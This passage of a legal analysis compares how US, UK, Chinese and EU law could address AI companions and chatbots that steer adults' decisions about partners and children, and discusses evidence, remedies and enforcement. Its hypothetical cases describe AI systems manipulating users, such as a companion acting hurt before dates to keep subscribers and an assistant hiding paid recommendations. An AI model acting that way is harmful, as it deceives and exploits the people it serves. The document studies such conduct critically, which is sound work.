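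California had argued that states have more power over what professionals tell their clients. The Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. But it accepted that states may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and may regulate professional conduct that involves speech, such as obtaining consent before an operation.

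A notice that an AI companion is software would probably fall within the first exception. A required warning that companions make people less likely to marry would be much riskier, because a court would ask for evidence that nobody has yet.

Instead of requiring a notice, Illinois extended its consumer fraud law in 2023 to pregnancy centres that misled women to interfere with their access to abortion or emergency contraception. A federal judge blocked the law within days, calling it "both stupid and very likely unconstitutional". One of its main defects was that it applied to centres that oppose abortion but not to clinics that provide it. A law that banned chatbots from talking women out of having children, but not into it, would have a similar defect.

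In 2024 New York's attorney general used existing fraud laws to sue several centres for promoting "abortion pill reversal", a hormone treatment for women who change their minds after taking the first of two abortion pills. Leading American obstetricians regard the treatment as unproven. Other centres that wanted to promote it went to federal court, and in December 2025 an appeals court upheld an order protecting them. They were sharing information free of charge because of their religious and moral beliefs, so the court thought this was probably not commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily.

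Organisations that give free advice are not always exempt from bans on misleading advertising, however. In *First Resort v. Herrera* (2017), a different appeals court let San Francisco apply such a ban to a centre that charged its clients nothing. The court treated the advertisements as commercial because the centre was competing for clients, and having clients helped it raise money. A campaign group that used its chatbot's popularity to attract donors might therefore be treated differently in California and New York.

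The Supreme Court has strengthened the protection of speech since *NIFLA*. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors discriminated by viewpoint when the state applied it to a counsellor who used only talk therapy. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers* (2026), it let a New Jersey group of pregnancy centres go to federal court to challenge a state subpoena for donor information, so regulators may face a constitutional dispute before they have collected their evidence.

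The same principles protect people on the other side. In *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), the US Supreme Court overturned a newspaper editor's conviction for printing an advertisement for legal abortions in New York.

False statements have some protection too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have military medals, even though the defendant had lied. States can still punish fraud, so a company would have little protection if it falsely said the pill causes infertility in order to sell a fertility-tracking app. The campaign group in case 4 makes no money from the lie, so a state would probably have to show that the lie caused a specific harm, such as an unwanted pregnancy. Even then, a court might protect the group.

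All this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. Figueroa notes that the parties reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, before a final ruling. If courts eventually decide that some output is not speech, states will have more freedom to regulate companion chatbots. But the campaign group wrote its false claims itself, so it could still argue strongly that its chatbot was only delivering the group's own speech.

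### Consumer law in the United Kingdom

In April 2025, Part 4 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the UK regulations that had implemented the UCPD. It keeps most of their structure, including their limit to transactional decisions, so it does not protect a decision to cancel a date or leave a husband unless the practice also influenced a decision about a product.

The British Act is clearer than the UCPD on case 2 because its definition of a commercial practice expressly includes promoting another trader's product. The assistant's provider could not argue, as a newspaper did in the EU case *RLvS*, that it was only promoting another business. Both the provider and the clinic would probably be in breach if they hid the payment and hiding it was likely to influence the user's decision.

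The Act also recognises that people may be vulnerable because of the circumstances they are in. This could cover a woman who has just had a miscarriage or a man whose wife has just left him, without anyone having to argue that grief resembles infirmity. The wording would help in case 1 if the companion exploited a subscriber's recent bereavement to get them to renew. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide that a company has broken these rules without going to court first, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

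In 2021, the CMA published guidance on how consumer law applies to fertility clinics that treat self-funded patients. Under the guidance, clinics should give clear prices that include all unavoidable costs, present success rates without misleading patients, and explain the evidence for optional extra treatments and their risks. The guidance covers the earlier regulations, but the new Act preserves the relevant principles.

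A clinic's chatbot that gave a 41-year-old woman the success rate for patients under 35 would be misleading her about the treatment, and the guidance would help an assessor explain why. But the guidance covers how clinics sell treatment, not how an assistant should answer someone who has not decided whether she wants a child.

Other British laws apply to those who sell nothing. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities to respect rights under the European Convention, so the ministry in case 3 would face the same questions about private life as a ministry in France or Germany. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send information that the sender knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial harm and without a reasonable excuse. That might cover a malicious version of the campaign chatbot in case 4, but it would not cover campaigners who believed their claims, or who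 lied because they thought it would make women happier.

### What China's companion rules forbid

China's Interim Measures for AI human-like interaction services cover AI that simulates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026) translated the full final text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. Three provisions are especially relevant to adults' decisions about partners and children.

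Article 8(5) concerns AI companions that cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. Article 8(6) forbids using psychological manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. None of these provisions has an age limit.

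Translators disagree about Article 8(5). Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the article's elements with "or", so damaging a relationship would be enough alone. In City-Yuwa's translation and in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a breach seems to require excessive catering and dependence as well as damage. On this narrower reading, an AI companion that told a woman to leave her husband, without excessively catering to her or making her dependent, might not breach the article.

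The companion in case 1 would probably be unlawful on the broader reading, although the company could argue that a man who has never met his date has no relationship to damage. If he had become dependent on the app and stopped seeing his friends because of it, the narrower reading would cover him too. An assessor could avoid the dispute by using Article 10 if the company's records showed that it wanted the companion to replace his social life.

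Article 19 requires providers to stop the service promptly when users ask to leave, and bars them from obstructing users by continuing the conversation. The pleading farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues collected appear to breach this rule directly, even if they delay an adult by only a few seconds.

The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions is the closest to Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. Both bans require harm as well as manipulation, but the Chinese ban covers harm to the user's lawful rights and interests, which may be broader than the significant harm the AI Act requires. China's Civil Code gives people a right to make their own decisions about marriage, and its law on women's rights protects a woman's right to have children and her freedom not to. An assessor could argue that manipulating someone into or out of marriage or parenthood harms these rights. That argument is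 untested, and the Measures do not define an unreasonable decision.

The final text is narrower than the draft in one respect. Mayer Brown (2026) describes draft provisions against false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour and misleading information that induces unreasonable decisions. The final Article 8(6) mentions only psychological manipulation "and other methods", so a regulator could still include lies, but only as "other methods".

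Minors and older people have additional protection. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must give older users guidance and prominent warnings. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that this approach to vulnerability is too simple and should also consider users' mental condition. Their proposal would help a severely depressed 35-year-old man, who now has only the general protection for adults.

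### Who escapes the Chinese rules

The Measures exclude question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so they probably would not cover the assistant in case 2. China's advertising law would still require advertisements to be recognisable as such. China also generally forbids clinics to freeze single women's eggs for non-medical reasons, so the clinic might not be able to sell the treatment to this user.

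Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures are unlikely to cover providers outside China. The fines are also small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious breaches and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. For a large company, an order to shut the service down is the more serious threat.

The Measures nevertheless had an immediate effect. By 15 July, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, had shut down the personas that users had created. Some users had talked to theirs every day for two years. The Measures do not ban romantic companions for adults, and Just Security reports that Doubao's maker, ByteDance, directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around conversations with characters. It is therefore unclear how many users permanently lost a companion.

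Safety assessments may also miss the kind of steering in case 1. Providers must complete one before launching a service, and again if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But according to Just Security, emotional dependence is not a separate category in the assessment. A company could report how long people use its companion without testing what the companion says about their dates.

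### Protecting relationships while promoting births

China may be concerned about users' relationships partly because of its birth rate. ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026) relays a remark by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, that regulators worry about chatbots taking people "out of the marriage market". Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* reports that China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth straight year.

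Concern about births is probably not the only reason for the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions often cite the American lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and that a Chinese standards body had already listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk. A government could want to prevent both suicides and low birth rates, and these rules might help with either.

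In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which is based on the Chinese draft, Xin (辛, 2026) sees a deeper difference between the two countries. American law lets people decide what relationship they want with a machine and intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and protects their place in a network of social relationships. The comparison fits the companion laws well, but a state that protects social relationships may also have views about which ones people should have.

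The Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the work on the Measures, has such views. In February 2026, it announced a month-long campaign against online content that exaggerated "fear of marriage" and "anxiety about childbirth", according to The Star's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content during Lunar New Year* (2026). Lingua Sinica reported that platforms had to remove speech that "promotes not marrying and not having children". Weibo suspended a woman's account after she joked that, if she had a husband and children, she would have to get up with a high fever to cook for them.

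This makes it doubtful that regulators would apply the Measures equally in both directions. If a companion tells a woman that marriage would make her miserable, an official could object that it has damaged her relationships or led her into an unreasonable decision. If it uses guilt to hurry her into marriage, the wording of Article 8(6) applies just as well, but the official's own agency wants more people to marry. A provider might even stop an honest companion from telling her about the drawbacks of having a child, because the provider could get into trouble for "anxiety about childbirth".

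The birth-promotion chatbot in case 3 would test this most directly. The Measures have no explicit exemption for public bodies, so they could apply if the chatbot built a continuing emotional relationship with its users. But enforcement would require one part of the government to act against another for pursuing government policy. In the United States, the Supreme Court accepted in *Maher v. Roe* (1977) that a state may favour childbirth over abortion, and the First Amendment does not require the government to be neutral in its own speech. Coercion could violate constitutional rights to marry or use contraception, but a frightening chatbot that people can close would probably not count as coercion.

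China's 2023 rules on generative AI are more useful than the companion rules for the campaign chatbot in case 4, because they prohibit false and harmful information and do not require an emotional relationship. They would cover both false claims that the pill causes infertility and false claims that frighten women out of having children. A regulator would have an additional reason to act against claims of the second kind.

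| Case | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companion discourages a date | Doubtful: FTC unfairness rule, if there is substantial injury | Partly: 2024 Act, if the pressure affects renewal or another decision about the product | Probably: Articles 8(5) and 10 of the Measures |
| 2. Hidden payment for recommending egg freezing | Yes: FTC deception rule | Yes: 2024 Act | Probably: advertising law |
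| 3. Government chatbot designed to raise births | Probably not, unless it coerces people | Possibly: Human Rights Act | Possibly on paper: Article 8(6), if the chatbot has an emotional relationship with users |
| 4. Campaign group's false claims | Doubtful: the First Amendment limits state fraud laws | Rarely: false communications offence, if the group knows the claims are false and intends harm | Yes: 2023 rules on generative AI |

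## Proving a breach and obtaining a remedy

In the EU, the subscriber in case 1 can complain to three authorities about his companion app. An AI authority would examine whether the app manipulated him, a consumer authority whether it unfairly pressured him to keep using it, and a data protection authority how the company used what he told it about being rejected. If a dating app had manipulated him instead, he could also go to the authority that enforces the DSA.

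| Law | Where to complain | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | The EU's AI Office or a national market surveillance authority | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| UCPD | A national consumer authority or, in some countries, a court | Varies by country; at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned for coordinated EU actions |
| GDPR | A national data protection authority | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
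| DSA, Article 25 | The national Digital Services Coordinator | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| DFA (proposed) | National authorities, or the Commission for infringements across most of the EU | 6% of annual turnover |

### Which AI authority is responsible

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed the division of responsibility between the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities. The AI Office is responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group, and for systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing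 the Article 5 bans on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans started to apply.

The assistants in cases 2 and 5 therefore probably fall to the AI Office. In case 1, this depends on whose model the company uses, which a subscriber may be unable to find out. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind the audit of five companion apps, found that none of the five disclosed which language models it used. Replika's terms said in 2023 that the company trained its own models, but by March 2026 they referred to other companies' models. A change like that could move oversight of an app from the AI Office to a national authority.

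The ministry in case 3 would probably answer to an authority in its own country. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says these authorities should be independent and impartial. But in April 2026 the page listed Ireland's contact point as the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, and sending that minister a complaint about another minister's chatbot would be awkward. The page listed no contact point for 19 of the 27 EU countries.

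Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain under the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. A consumer group could therefore report the companion without first finding a harmed subscriber. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not require it to investigate.

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* explains how to reach the AI Office. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the suspected breach in detail. The form covers only breaches of the AI Act, so the hidden payment in case 2 needs a separate complaint to a consumer authority. The AI Office may forward a complaint that belongs with a national authority if the complainant consents.

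A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Omnibus sets no such deadline for complaints from the public. A consumer group may therefore do better to persuade its national authority to make the request.

### Collecting the evidence

The subscriber should first save his dated conversations with the app, its notifications and his payment records. Under the GDPR, he can ask the company for a copy of his personal data, and it must normally reply within a month. The copy should include his messages and probably anything the company inferred about him, such as a label marking him as lonely. Messages he sent to friends at the time may be just as useful.

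A consumer group can supplement his records by using test accounts to compare how the companion responds to plans for romantic dates and to other plans. The testers should record the date and app version of each test, because an update may change the companion's behaviour.

Neither he nor the group can normally see inside the company, where the strongest evidence is.

| Evidence | What it could show in case 1 | Who can obtain it |
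|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | The companion sounds hurt mainly before dates | The subscriber, an authority or a court |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) | The company told the companion to sound hurt | An authority or a court |
| Training objective | Training rewarded replies that kept people chatting | An authority or a court |
| Retention experiments | Hurt replies kept more people in the app than neutral ones | An authority or a court |
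| Staff messages | Managers knew why the replies worked | An authority, a court or a whistleblower |

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum fine for false or incomplete information about an AI system as €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. The Office can also impose daily penalties until the company complies.

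Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can also order a company to explain its system and preserve documents. It should order preservation early, because companies often replace prompts and models, and the companion that steered someone in March may no longer exist in December. Inspectors can copy records and question staff, but they can enter only premises in the EU. None of the companies behind the five apps in the AI Accountability Lab's study is based there.

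The Commission says national authorities can obtain documentation, data sets and source code. But the AI Act's specific provisions on data sets and source code cover high-risk systems, and most AI companions are probably not high-risk. For those companions, an authority would have to rely on its general power to demand documents and technical information about a product.

Besliu (2025), in *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, argues that the word "purposefully" in Article 5 creates a heavy burden of proof, because regulators need internal documents that have so far emerged only through leaks. This is partly right. Internal documents would help an authority answer a company that called the behaviour incidental, but the authority does not need a document admitting intent, because the European Commission's reading also covers unintended manipulation. Employees can send internal documents anonymously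 through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

AI Accountability Lab goes further and treats the choice of a known dark pattern as sufficient evidence of the designer's intent. That inference seems too strong, since a small company may copy a competitor's design without knowing how it works. The company's own retention experiments would be much better evidence of intent.

Under consumer law, an authority or court can require a trader to substantiate a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the trader cannot. This would help prove a breach if the clinic in case 2 exaggerated its success rates, but a hurt-sounding reply about a date contains no factual claim for the company to substantiate.

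### Why these cases are hard to prove

Suppose an assistant persuades a 34-year-old woman to wait before trying for a child, and at 41 she finds that she cannot conceive. In those seven years she changed jobs and separated from one partner, and the next partner was unsure about children. The assistant may have influenced her, but these circumstances did too.

The delay can also prevent the AI Office from acting, because it has five years to do so, starting when the infringement happens or, if it continues, when it ends. If the company removed the manipulative design when she was 35, the period would run out when she was 40, before she knew she had lost anything.

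Nobody else saw her conversations, and she may have deleted them. If she still has them, proving her case could mean giving a court years of private conversations about her partners. She may reasonably prefer to lose the claim.

There is also no record of what she would have done without the assistant. Her memory is weak evidence, because someone who regrets waiting may come to believe she had always wanted to start sooner. A message she sent her sister before the conversations began, saying she hoped to be pregnant by the summer, would be far more convincing.

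A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the effect on a group of users.

### A test with 9,300 people in each group

Suppose a regulator suspects that an AI companion's remarks about parenthood lower the share of users who say they intend to have a child from 40% to 38%. The fairest test would be to switch the remarks off for a randomly chosen half of existing users, since deliberately exposing new people to suspected manipulation would be hard to justify. After some months, the regulator would ask both groups whether they intend to have a child.

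The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ (0.40 − 0.38)² ≈ 9,300

The 1.96 sets two-sided significance at 5%, so if the remarks have no effect, the test has only a 5% chance of wrongly finding one in either direction. The 0.84 sets power at 80%, so if the fall really is two points, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The middle part of the formula measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance.

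The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so small effects take far more people to detect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,500 people per group, but detecting a fall to 39% would take about 37,500. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the regulator would have to start the original test with about 11,700 in each group.

Few academic teams could run a test this large. The month-long ChatGPT trial had 981 participants, and comparing two groups drawn from them could reliably detect a fall only if it was at least eight or nine points. A company could easily run the larger test, because 18,600 people are less than 1% of the 2,000,000 users in the earlier dating app example. The company may already have run similar experiments to see which messages keep people subscribed, and an authority should ask for those first.

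People's stated intentions to have children are a weak substitute for data on births. Someone who intends to have a child may not find a partner or be able to conceive, while others have children they never planned. A user may also repeat what the chatbot has just told her and change her mind a month later. Similarly, when Hackenburg and colleagues followed people up, most of the effect on policy opinions had faded.

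Suppose that half of those who intend to have a child do so within five years, and nobody else does. The fall in intention from 40% to 38% would then lower the share of people who have a child from 20% to 19%. The regulator would need to follow about 24,600 people per group for five years to detect that difference. The effect on births could be smaller still if those who gave up the intention were already the least likely to have a child.

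A measure closer to the decision is usually better, such as whether people went on the dates they had mentioned or stopped taking the pill.

Even a clear result would do little for an individual claimant. Among users who heard the remarks, 62% do not intend to have a child, but 60% would not have intended to anyway. On these net figures, the remarks account for only one in 31 of the users who do not intend to have a child. A regulator can use this result as evidence of a likely effect, but a user who claims damages normally has to show that the companion probably changed her own decision.

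### What an authority can order

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is much lower for small companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, it is normally the higher of a fixed sum and 7% of turnover, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. An AI companion company with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a fine of at most €700,000.

An order to change the product may matter more to users than a fine. The AI Office can require a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. It can also accept binding commitments and close the case, for instance if the company in case 1 promises that its companion will stop acting hurt about users' dates. That would help subscribers quickly, but it would not settle whether the old behaviour was unlawful.

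The DFA and a related proposal on cooperation between consumer authorities would let the Commission investigate some companies itself. Jones Day reports that this power would cover infringements that harm consumers in at least two thirds of EU countries, representing two thirds of the EU's population. The Italian authorities would still be responsible for an app that manipulated people only in Italy.

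### Going to court

Fines imposed by the AI Office go to the EU's budget, so a user who wants compensation has to claim it separately. The AI Act gives no express right to damages. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm.

People may still be able to enforce the bans themselves. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports the Commission's view that individuals and organisations can enforce the new bans on sexual imagery directly in court. The bans on manipulation are in the same article of the law, so the same reasoning should apply to them. A court might order the company to stop, but national law would determine whether it could award damages.

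Representative actions are more promising. Under a 2020 directive, approved consumer organisations can sue traders on behalf of many people, and since 27 July 2026 this has included suing over breaches of the AI Act. An organisation that only wants the court to stop a practice does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence, so the organisation could obtain the retention experiments without waiting for a regulator. These actions can be brought only against traders, which excludes most ministries and campaign groups.

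Consumer law also gives individuals a right to compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract. The woman in case 2 might recover some of what she paid for egg freezing if knowing about the payment would have stopped her from buying it. The subscriber in case 1 might recover some of his fees, but a refund would be a strange remedy if he would happily have paid for the app and cares instead about the girlfriend he might have had.

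The GDPR allows compensation for distress caused by a company's misuse of personal data. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that claimants must prove actual damage as well as a breach. Awards may be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had lost control of their Facebook data. Someone whose AI companion unlawfully exploited their miscarriage should receive more, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

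### The new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not clearly cover software. If a company substantially modifies an old app after that date, the modified version may count as a new product.

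The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Its preamble describes this as certified damage that affects someone's general state of health and could require treatment. A woman who developed severe depression because an AI companion had isolated her could therefore claim, but ordinary sadness after a cancelled date would not be enough.

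The new directive's list of damage does not include a lost choice, so neither the mother who adores her daughter nor the man who likes living alone could claim for one. If the loss led to depression, the depression would be the damage. An unwanted pregnancy might count as personal injury, but courts have not yet settled this under the directive.

The directive makes some things easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, and a claimant could argue that Article 5 of the AI Act is such a rule. If technical or scientific complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. A company would reply that the mixed motives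 behind a break-up are not a technical difficulty.

A chatbot's provider could also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper defective. The provider of a chatbot that gave false fertility advice would certainly cite this judgment. A claimant could answer that the newspaper merely carried the advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced it, and that the new directive names software as a product. The claimant's argument seems better, but nobody has tested it in court.

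### Enforcement so far

As of 5 December 2026, no authority in the EU appears to have published a decision applying Article 5's bans on manipulation or exploitation to an AI system. There may be undisclosed investigations. The AI Office must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments, but the Omnibus does not require it to announce each investigation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests under the AI Act on 29 August 2026. Mondaq reports that some concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None is known to concern advice about partners or children.

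Two other prominent Commission actions relied on the DSA, though they are easily mistaken for Article 5 cases. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the investigation of X that the Commission opened in January 2026 over sexualised images made with X's chatbot, Grok. In December, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude pictures.

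*Article 74* (2024), a commentary on the AI Act, notes that national authorities must report prohibited practices to the Commission every year. If a small authority acts against a companion app without much publicity, the case may first become visible in its annual report.

The best-known European action against a companion app relied on data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and noted that the app was meant to affect users' moods. But its legal objections were that Replika did not properly inform users and had no valid legal basis for using children's data, because children cannot make a binding contract under Italian law. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without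 a valid legal basis, informing users inadequately and having had no age checks.

The Garante did not have to show that Replika had manipulated anyone or changed a decision. That makes the GDPR a practical way to act against a companion app, but the case is not a precedent on steering users' decisions. A company could correct its privacy notice, check ages and find a valid legal basis for processing data, and its companion could still sound hurt whenever a user went on a date.

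In a similar case, the Garante fined Character.AI €158,000 on 3 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. The investigation had begun in November 2024. When investigators tested the app's age check, someone who gave a 15-year-old's birth date could still register. The accounts of users who declared themselves minors were public by default. The company had also assessed the risks to users' data too late and had not clearly explained how it used that data. The Garante ordered changes and gave the company 120 days to report on them.

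In July 2026, AI Accountability Lab knew of no other GDPR fines against companion apps and no consumer law investigations into them. It suspects that the Italian cases have had little deterrent effect, because it found similar breaches in other apps. Of the five it examined, only Replika had appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires. This suggests that enforcement may change the company it targets but have little effect on competitors.

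A consumer authority looking for a first case would probably do best with one like case 2. It could use the contract between the clinic and the assistant's provider to prove a hidden payment, and it would not need to show whether the woman would otherwise have had a child.
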